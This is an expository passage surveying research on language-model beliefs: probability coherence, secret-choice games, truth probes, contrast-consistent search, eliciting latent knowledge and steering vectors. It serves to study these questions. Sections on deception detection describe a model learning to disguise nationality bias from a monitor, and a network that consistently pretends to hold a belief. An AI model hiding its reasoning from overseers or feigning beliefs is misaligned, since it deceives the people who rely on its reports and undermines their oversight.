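Other researchers have tested models' stated probabilities against the rules of probability, with worse results. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models' judgments often broke these rules, in some of the same systematic ways as people's. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports frequent violations when models gave their probabilities in separate conversations. The stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, where they could see their earlier answers.

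Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested more recent models on the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 60% chance of being careful, and its latest claim has a 90% chance of being true if it is careful and a 50% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that the claim is true must then be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Potash asked models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations. The models had to judge the source from its track record. The test was whether their direct answer matched the one implied by the component probabilities.

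GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within about two percentage points on average. The other five models were less coherent, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent. All seven did well when the problem stated every number and they only had to calculate. The gaps were largest for claims that combined several linked parts and whose evidence was described in phrases such as "most sources are careful".

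Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate answers that vary with the wording from judgments that conflict in every wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. Most of GLM's gap varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, but a substantial part of Gemini's remained across wordings. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a tester can use incoherence as a warning sign without knowing the right answer.

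These results are compatible with the success of the single-number account. Smolin and Wilder inferred z separately for each case, from questions about a single event. Their test did not require the z for "the claim is true" to fit with the z for "the source is careful". A model could therefore have a stable degree of belief about each event without those beliefs being coherent together.

*Are language models rational?* distinguishes irrational systems from arational ones. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because the standards of rationality do not apply to it. A model whose answers break the rules of probability could be either. Opus and GPT nearly satisfied those rules without seeing their other answers, which makes it harder to dismiss their stated probabilities as mere strings of digits.

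### Words and actions that disagree

Models also act in ways that do not match the probabilities they state. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites work that found such mismatches when models placed bets, decided whether to use a tool and responded to users who challenged them. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models can often state their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it, even when mistakes carry severe penalties.

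In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models chose whether to accept a series of work contracts and estimated their chances of success. Their choices were approximately rational given those estimates, and they did badly mainly because they were overconfident.

A mismatch between a model's words and actions is hard to interpret because actions, like bets, depend on preferences as well as beliefs. Suppose a model says an event has a 60% chance, then turns down a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. It may not believe what it said, or it may dislike bets. The single-number account allows for a dislike of bets because it gives each question its own threshold. If this model's threshold for bets were 70%, a z of 0.6 would explain both answers. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than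 to make an equivalent decision described differently. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Thresholds can compensate for a mismatch only if it is about the same in every case. They cannot help if the wording changes which of two patients the model considers more likely to be ill. Even when thresholds can compensate, the more they differ from the instructions, the less a z of 0.6 means what people ordinarily mean by a 60% chance.

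In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), researchers gave models fabricated evidence about questions that nobody could answer. As they added more evidence, the models became 48 percentage points more likely to commit to an answer, but their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. To explain both changes with a single degree of belief, we would have to suppose either that the decision to commit was extremely sensitive to small changes in belief or that the stated probability was a poor measure of belief.

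Yamin and colleagues found a way to detect such a failure without knowing a model's preferences. If a model gives a group of patients the same 30% chance of having a disease, and that figure captures all the model's information about them, the patients it chooses to treat should be no more likely to have the disease than the others. In clinical tasks covering four medical settings, the models' actions did carry information about who was ill beyond their stated probabilities, though only a little for the strongest models.

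### Twenty questions with no object in mind

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot asked to think of an object does not settle on one, and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, the chatbot will name an object that fits those answers, but it may name a different one if the user regenerates the reply.

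Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, turned the game into an experiment. They gave a model ten numbers or ten objects and told it to choose one secretly. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which item the model had chosen, so that the question could not affect the main game. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025 with both numbers and objects, and three of them with extended reasoning as well. In nearly every game, the answer changed at least once. When GPT-4o played with numbers, its answer changed on 43% of turns, although an AI judge found no contradictions in what GPT-4o said during the games.

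Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' internal beliefs drift. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the models may never have made a choice to drift from. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked for their choice, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. Before that question, each model had processed the same text in every run and therefore had the same activations, whether it went on to name the third option or the seventh. When the text did contain a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared.

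This is a strong objection, but it rules out only choices that vary from run to run. A network could compute the same choice from the list every time, for example by always taking the largest number, and use it for each answer. The spread of answers makes this unlikely for the models that Shkolnikov tested. Luo and colleagues also trained a Qwen model to keep its reported choice steady. The choice then changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but the judge still found contradictions in every game, which suggests that a model's reported choice need not guide its play.

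*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose "cat" and "car" both fit a game of Hangman so far, and the player guesses T. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret. But a model that sees only the public conversation has the same reply probabilities in either case, so it cannot be reliably correct in both. The theorem does not apply if the conversation determines the secret or if the model can keep private notes. In the paper's experiments, giving models a private memory restored their consistency.

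### Consistent answers without a choice

A host can also answer consistently without choosing a number. Suppose the secret number is supposed to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a player asks whether it is above 2. A host who picked a number at random beforehand will say yes half the time. A host with no number can toss a coin to decide and, after a yes, treat 3 and 4 as equally likely from then on. Whatever the player asks, both hosts have the same probability of giving any particular sequence of answers.

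*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports simulations of Bulls and Cows, a game in which players try to guess a five-digit number and learn how many digits they got right. A computer player needed 5.92 guesses on average whether or not the host had a number. So even with unlimited records of finished games, no one could tell which kind of host had produced them.

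Real chatbots fall well short of the ideal host. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. In every game, it said it had picked a number, then contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed 73685, it replied that only two digits were right. This happens partly because many chat products discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn. Some newer systems keep that reasoning, so the model can write the number down there.

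Rewinding a game can show that the host has no fixed secret, even when a record of the game cannot. Baldelli and colleagues stopped games partway through and made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that still fitted the game so far. A host with a fixed secret should say yes only to the word it named in the first copy. Ordinary chat models of all sizes failed this test.

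The game shows that a model's report of an earlier choice is weak evidence that it made one, because the question may prompt the model to make up an answer on the spot. The game tells us much less about beliefs in general, since a secret choice has to be made and stored during the conversation, whereas information about Australia's capital can be in the weights before the conversation begins. Luo and colleagues' experiment concerns only a model's beliefs about its own secret choices, although their title suggests more broadly that models lack stable beliefs.

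### What more questions can settle

A new kind of question, such as a bet on the placebo or a copy of a half-finished game, usually helps where more questions of the same kind do not, just as finding x and y from x + y = 5 takes a second, different equation.

However, passing a behavioural test is only limited evidence of what a model believes. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model's stated beliefs and actions meet both of their conditions, some nearly rational agent could hold those exact beliefs and behave as the model does. They also prove the converse, so no test of this type can be stricter without further assumptions. Meeting the conditions shows that the model could be such an agent, but other systems could produce the same behaviour.

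One of them is a network that pretends consistently, like the deceptive network in the previous section. If it represented a patient's risk as high but answered all sixteen questions as if the risk were low, its z would be low and would predict its answers as well as an honest model's z predicts that model's answers. A seventeenth question would expose the pretence only if the network didn't answer that one as if the risk were low too.

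## Reading beliefs from activations with probes

A network that consistently pretends to hold a belief gives the same answers as one that actually holds it, but their activations may differ. Researchers look for such differences with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to use activations to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true. This is like using a brain scan to infer whether someone believes the sentence they are reading. But a probe can sort true statements from false ones without detecting what the network believes.

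### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements whose truth they already know, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They run each statement through a language model and record the activations in one layer, usually at the last word, because the vectors for earlier words contain no information about later ones. A linear probe turns these activations, a, into a number between 0 and 1:

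q = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts w and b until q is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model does not change. The vector w gives a *truth direction*, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. For example, if w = (1, −1) and b = 0, activations of (3, 1) give q = 0.88 and activations of (1, 3) give q = 0.12. The trained probe can classify new statements from their activations alone.

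In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method from earlier that year, which used small neural networks as probes instead of linear ones. They trained each probe on several subjects and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed just by learning about animals or cities. On Meta's LLaMA 30B, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject and the layer.

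They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The ranges below cover three layers.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated, with no negated statements in training | Negated, with negated statements on the other subject in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
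| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the last column had also trained on the original, unnegated versions of the test statements. A probe that had found the model's representation of truth should have done much better. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so the probes that scored below 50% had learned something that often led to the wrong answer once a statement contained "not".

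### More than one direction

Later work suggests why. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found different truth directions for plain and negated statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark considered the possibility that models represent the truth of each type of statement linearly but have no single truth feature. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues found that plain and negated statements do share a representation of truth, but that it occupies more than one dimension.

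A two-dimensional toy example shows how this could produce the failures above. Suppose the first number in the activations depends only on whether the statement is true, while the second also changes sign if the statement contains "not".

| Statement | Activations (x, y) | Score from x + 2y | Score from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, plain | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
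| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A simple way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Using only plain statements gives the direction (1, 2). The resulting score, x + 2y, is positive for every true plain statement and negative for every false one, but it has the wrong sign for every negated statement. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the second dimension cancels out and the score becomes x, which has the correct sign for all four kinds of statement.

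So a probe can fail on negated statements even though the model represents whether they are true. Researchers could fix this because they knew to vary negation in their examples. Some other property might coincide with truth in all of those examples, and they would not notice until they tested a statement that had one without the other.

A probe can also fail because it was trained to detect the wrong property. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on games of Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62–75% accurate, but probes trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The survey argues that a claim about a linear direction is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. Anyone claiming that a model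 has a "truth direction" therefore needs to specify which statements the claim covers and where in the network the direction is found.

### Truth and its companions

People can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most claims about the effects of a minimum wage. Among the statements that remain, the true ones also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and found in textbooks. A probe may therefore learn to detect one of those properties instead of truth, and training on more varied sentences cannot fully solve this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to training a classifier on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognize grass instead of cows, and then misclassify a cow on a beach as a camel.

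A probe might also detect whether most people believe a statement, or how likely the statement is to appear in text, rather than whether it is true. Researchers could test for this with common misconceptions, which are false but often repeated. But they can use only the misconceptions they know about. If they believe one themselves, they will label it as true, and a probe that detects common opinion will then score higher than one that detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found a likely example in the data they used, where the statement that humans have five senses was labelled as true.

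### Learning from consistency instead of labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations for each version. The two versions differ in their last word as well as their truth. To try to remove the difference the word makes, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No".

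They then train a linear probe. Write q(E) for its output on a statement and q(not-E) for its output on the negation. For each pair, the probe tries to minimize

(q(E) + q(not-E) − 1)² + min(q(E), q(not-E))².

The first term is zero if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Hess and Levine (2024) describe this term as a measure of incoherence in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. The second term favors confident outputs. Without it, a probe that output 0.5 for every statement would have a perfect score.

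| q(E) | q(not-E) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show that training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore say that the method could reveal at most what a model believes, not how strongly. To measure degrees of belief, they suggest using statements about chance. For instance, after a prompt that describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, "The ball drawn is purple" would be labelled 0.4.

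The loss also does not determine which end of the scale means "true". If q(E) is 0.99 and q(not-E) is 0.01, swapping the two values leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so a probe could never score below 50%. They note that conjunctions could, in principle, identify the true group without labels. Joining a statement from each group with "and" produces a false statement, so the probe should put it in the false group.

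Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards particular answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with incorrectly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on the same model stayed above 80%. UnifiedQA seemed to give wrong answers while its activations still contained the right ones.

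### What consistency leaves open

The loss is zero only if one output is 1 and the other is 0, and it is zero whichever of them is 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can therefore satisfy it perfectly. Take the property of containing the letter k. For a question with a k, let q(E) = 1 and q(not-E) = 0, and for one without, let q(E) = 0 and q(not-E) = 1. The loss is zero in both cases:

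(1 + 0 − 1)² + min(1, 0)² = 0,

(0 + 1 − 1)² + min(0, 1)² = 0.

The loss requires only that the output flip when the statement is negated, so an even simpler solution is to output 0 when the statement contains "not" and 1 otherwise.

The theorem shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe might not be able to express most of them, and training might never find them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each question. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of those trained with the Burns loss instead identified the random word with 100% accuracy. Since the same word appeared in both versions of a question, these probes must have been responding to the combination of the word and the answer.

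In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice that the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. This result is less clear because the prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which gave the model some reason to defer to her. But the activations also differed between positive and negative reviews, though less prominently, and the method found the more prominent difference. In a third experiment, the prompt always described Alice's general outlook in the same words and didn't give her opinion on any particular text. Almost half of the probes still learned to predict her opinion of texts about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

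Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble on LLaMA 30B with pairs of short statements and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe was mostly detecting "not". Those figures come from a probe with a hidden layer. Subtracting each group's average activation would make it much harder for a linear probe to separate the groups this way, because its average score before the sigmoid would be the same for both. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results with the other variants they tried.

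One could ask for more consistency. Hess and Levine suggest training probes on related statements, so that their outputs also have to satisfy rules such as

q(E or F) = q(E) + q(F) − q(E and F).

A test of logical consistency would rule out a probe that only detected "not". But suppose Alice has an opinion on every statement and never contradicts herself. If we assign 1 to the statements she accepts and 0 to those she rejects, these values satisfy all the laws of probability, even if she is wrong about the facts. No test of logical consistency could therefore distinguish a probe that tracks Alice's opinions from one that tracks the truth or the model's beliefs.

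### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation needs to meet before we call it a belief. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it rules out | What could still meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on statements the model should know about | Patterns unrelated to truth | Whether most people believe the statement |
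| Coherence | The readings respect logic and probability, and survive rephrasing | Patterns that depend on wording, such as the presence of "not" | The opinions of any consistent person |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activations works across subjects | A pattern that works for cities but not for numbers | Whether an encyclopedia would state it |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in a role suited to belief, to produce its output | An idle pattern, such as the neuron with zero outgoing weights | An assumption accepted for a practical purpose |

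Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy on settled questions as a starting point, which would let researchers look for false beliefs later. Beliefs can be reasonable but wrong, as they would be in a model trained only on falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading much of the internet. They also want beliefs to explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do that better.

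Uniformity is the most pragmatic of the four criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept that a model that tracked truth differently for every subject had beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use a probe trained on cities to find out what it believed about medicine. Two functionally equivalent networks could differ in uniformity, so a probe might find a belief-like representation in one but not the other.

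Use is the hardest criterion to test, because we rarely know what a model is trying to do. True beliefs help both someone who wants to inform people and someone who wants to deceive them, but the two will say different things. Researchers can alter a representation and see whether performance gets worse. If it does, the representation affects the output, but it may not function as a belief.

Meeting all four conditions would still leave some doubt about whether a representation is the model's belief. A representation of what an encyclopedia would state could be accurate on settled facts, coherent and uniform, and the model could well use it to predict text. It would differ from the model's own belief only where the model believed encyclopedias were wrong.

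Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes. They trained some probes on the vectors that pass from layer to layer and others on the output of single attention heads. The larger models met the accuracy criterion well, and moving activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. When the training data covered diverse subjects, the truth directions were consistent across them. Coherence was only moderate. The probes on single attention heads gave the most encouraging results.

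These findings are considerably more favourable than those from 2023. The role of diverse training data fits the toy example, in which balanced data removed the misleading dimension. Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some philosophical accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism. The moderate coherence matters for that argument because a reading that changes between logically related statements is hard to treat as a single view of the world. Finding one direction that works for every subject in the training data is also easier than finding a direction in one subject that carries over to another.

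*Use* has some support from a different task. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models rarely retract wrong answers, and that whether they do depends on what a belief probe reads in their activations. The same belief direction still influenced retraction after further training had taught the models to retract more often. This is better evidence than a change in the answer to "Is this statement true?", because a model's belief about whether its answer is correct ought to affect whether it retracts that answer.

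### When the probe and the answer disagree

Probes are often more accurate than the answers of the model they read. This could mean that the model knows the right answer but outputs a different one. Liu, Casper and colleagues tested this interpretation in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their example, a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe favours "no".

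They compared how confident the model and the probe were in the correct answer, dividing the confidence scale at one third and two thirds. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement. In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They keep the quotation marks because deception requires an intention, which this comparison does not measure. In *heterogeneity*, the model and the probe do well on different questions, and one is often unsure where the other is right.

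The accuracy of GPT-J on three sets of questions was as follows.

| | General yes-or-no questions | Science exam questions | Factual claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

On the first two sets, confident contradictions were rare for both models. Most of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. Suppose a model answers "yes" with 90% confidence to 100 obscure questions and gets 50 of them right. A probe whose outputs all fall between 0.4 and 0.6 might get 55 right. The probe is more accurate, but it doesn't show that the model internally represented the correct answer to any of the questions.

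Averaging the probe's predictions with the model's own answers helped GPT-J most on the science questions, where the combination beat the probe alone by almost two points. If the probe had captured everything the model knew, including the model's answers would not have helped. Liu and colleagues infer that questions and probes draw on partly different pathways through the network.

Only the factual claims produced a significant number of cases that fit the "deception" pattern, and the probe also made many errors on them. The model's answers on this set were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the result. The probes had also trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After similar training, GPT2-XL's answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on the factual claims, but the probe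 stayed 1.7 points ahead on the general questions.

Even a confident, accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not what he believes, since he invests according to his own predictions. Similarly, if a model is reliably mistaken about some subject, a probe trained on true labels could learn to reverse its errors. The model would then appear to be lying whenever its output disagreed with the probe.

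### What the model knows and what a person would conclude

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the general form of these problems, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. The aim is to train a probe or a more elaborate reader to report what a model knows, including things that people cannot check.

In the standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The people train a probe to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's activations, using labels they supply.

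| Situation | What the system knows | What a person would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | It is there | It is there |
| A thief has taken it, and the camera shows an empty stand | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief has taken it and put a photograph of it in front of the camera | It is gone | It is there |

One possible reader reports what the system knows, while another reports what a person would conclude from the camera. They give the same answers in the first two situations, so labelled examples of those situations cannot distinguish them. They disagree in the third, the important one, but people cannot label it correctly because they have been fooled. If such a case got into the training data, its label would be wrong, and training would favour the reader that imitates people.

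Researchers therefore cannot identify what the system knows from labels of this kind. They could stage a theft and use a second, hidden camera to label it correctly. That would rule out a reader that reports what a person would conclude from one camera, but a reader that reports what a person would conclude from both would still fit the labels. Each improvement in the labels leaves another such reader, until people can check everything the system knows and no longer need a reader.

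Besides fitting the labels, training tends to find whatever is easiest to read from the activations, which might be the system's own knowledge. But a language model has to predict what people write, so it may already represent what they would conclude, and a probe might read that with little extra computation. Farquhar and colleagues saw this problem on a small scale when their probes picked out Alice's opinion. They could detect the mistake because they knew whether each review was positive, but in the vault example nobody would know the right answer. They expect future methods that avoid labels to also have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

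### Directions that move with the context

Most truth probes are trained on isolated statements, but people want to use them on conversations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) treats the effect of context as a geometric transformation of how a model represents a statement's truth. Two kinds of transformation would have very different implications for belief.

Suppose that, without any context, a true statement has activations of (1, 0), a false one has (−1, 0), and the probe uses only the first number. A long conversation might rotate all the activations by 120 degrees, moving the true statement to about (−0.5, 0.87) and the false one to (0.5, −0.87). The model would separate them as well as before, and later layers might still read them correctly, but the probe would classify the true one as false. Alternatively, the conversation might leave the direction that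 separates true from false unchanged and move one statement from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), which would look like a change of belief about that statement.

The probe's output can change from "true" to "false" either because the model's belief changed or because the direction that represents truth moved. To find out which happened, a researcher could insert statements that the conversation gave no reason to doubt, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", at the same point. If the probe misclassifies those too, the direction has probably moved, and the probe needs retraining with the conversation included. If it classifies them correctly, it becomes more likely that the model's belief about the disputed statement changed. Even then, the model might represent only what the user believes or what the assistant is about to say.

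Herrmann and Levinstein do not require beliefs to be stable over time, partly because nobody had good measurements of how these readings change. They suggest it might be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, so that new information does not usually change unrelated beliefs.

### No answer key for lies

A deception detector is much harder to check than a probe for the capital of Australia, which researchers can look up in an atlas. Whether a model is deceiving someone depends on its beliefs and aims, which researchers can't look up. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to evaluate a detector, because they would have to be able to label those examples confidently as deceptive or honest.

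Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without considering what its owner believes. But a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues want detectors for deception like the bluff, since a model capable of it might also try to defeat other safeguards.

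It can be hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it is deliberately deceiving or acting out of habit. In one example, a model that summarized loan applications earned rewards for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language. It might have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or training might have given it a habit of describing some nationalities harshly, so a researcher who labelled all its summaries as deceptive would be guessing.

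A prompt meant only to make a model lie can also change its beliefs. Smith and colleagues show that some prompts appear to persuade the model. If they do, a statement that contradicts what the model said in another context is honest, not deceptive. A similar problem arises in the work of Burns and colleagues, who put wrong answers at the start of the prompt and assumed that these would affect what the model said but not what it knew. The probe's steady accuracy supports this assumption only if we already trust the probe to read the model's knowledge.

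Researchers who tried to detect lies instead of deception would not need to know a model's aims, but they would still need to know its beliefs to label the examples. They can also take labels from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, where it sometimes states a plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues considered this sound for the models of 2025, but doubted that it would be a complete solution for later ones. A detector developed on simple cases might also work on complex ones, as often happens in machine learning, but researchers would need reliably labelled complex cases to confirm it.

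Another option is to train a model to deceive, so that researchers know what behavior they trained into it. Smith and colleagues find this promising, but they point out that it may still be unclear whether the model is lying. Training a model to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia could teach it to lie, or it could change its belief that the capital is Canberra.

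## Testing beliefs by changing them

Researchers can test whether training has changed a model's belief or only taught it to lie by looking for other effects. For example, a model trained to call Sydney Australia's capital might also place the country's parliament there and stand by the claim when someone objects. Researchers can also change a model's activations while it runs. Interventions like these can distinguish states that look the same to an observer, though they leave other ambiguities.

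### What intervention adds

Suppose one layer of a network contains two numbers, which are both 1 when the statement in the prompt is true and both −1 when it is false. The network's answer depends only on the first number. A second network computes the same two numbers, but its answer depends only on the second. The two networks give the same answer to every prompt, and a probe on this layer works equally well for both. But if a researcher changes the first number from 1 to −1 during a run and leaves the second alone, only the first network changes its answer.

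Changing a number inside the network can show that the number affects the output, as the "use" criterion requires, but not what the number represents. A researcher could change the network's answer from "true" to "false" by altering its representation of the fact, its estimate of what the user thinks, or the score of the next word. Only the first change should also affect answers to other questions that depend on the fact.

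### Different vectors with the same effect

Researchers can steer a model towards honesty by adding a vector to its activations, such as the average activations for honest prompts minus the average for dishonest ones. If this makes the model more honest, it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model represents honesty along that direction.

A short argument shows why this may not follow. Write h for the activations in one layer, o(h) for the scores of the possible next tokens, v for the steering vector and α for its strength. If α is small,

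o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

J is the Jacobian, a table with a row for every token and a column for every activation. Each entry gives the rate at which that token's score changes with that activation. Now suppose that some other vector w satisfies Jw = 0. Then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv,

so v and v + w have the same first-order effect on the output. The same is true of v + 2w, v + 3w and so on. The vectors w for which Jw = 0 make up the *null space* of J.

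For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the only score is their sum, so J = (1 1). Adding (1, 0) raises the score by 1, and so does adding (2, −1), because the difference between them, (1, −1), doesn't change the score. Many other changes also raise the score by 1, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 5.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* to claim that steering vectors are fundamentally non-identifiable. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each one, then used classifiers to score the trait in the models' text. They measured the change in scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated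 values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

They also compared vectors found by two different methods. The cosine between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. Even so, d stayed below 0.27.

### How far the steering result goes

The algebra is correct, but it does not show that a real model's Jacobian has nonzero vectors in its null space. Llama's Jacobian has many more rows than columns, because the vocabulary is far larger than the 4,096 activations in a layer, and the null space of a matrix with that shape may contain only the zero vector. In the last layer, the diversity condition in the theorem by Roeder and colleagues rules out any other vectors. The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, so v and v + w are equivalent in general only if w is in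 the null space for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from how activations varied across 200 prompts. The activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 dimensions in Llama, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. But 200 vectors, one per prompt, can vary in at most 199 dimensions, whatever the model. More importantly, a direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the low-variation directions are the same as those that don't affect the output.

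In the main tests, the added vectors had length 1 regardless of the length of v, so if v was much longer, the researchers were comparing two nearly identical vectors. In another test the lengths matched, and the added vector changed the models' outputs substantially. For formality, steering moved Llama's next-token scores by a distance of 119, and the added vector moved them by another 64. Across the five traits, the added vector moved Llama's scores 54–84% as far as steering had, and Qwen's 85–105% as far. A vector in the null space would have moved them by roughly zero.

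The paper emphasizes that adding the random vector changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector did, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. This difference would be expected even without a null space. Replacing v means removing one vector and adding another at roughly right angles, so the total change is √2 times as long as adding the random vector alone. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower because v affected its scores more than a random vector did. For formality in Llama, combining the effects of v and the random vector at right angles gives √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, and the measured change was 137.

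It is also unclear how much the steering changed the traits. The values of d compare one steered output with another, so they would be small if neither vector had much effect. This could explain why two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 produced similar sentiment. Some differences were not negligible, however. In a test with several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to find the vectors. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but truthfulness is the trait that matters most for belief.

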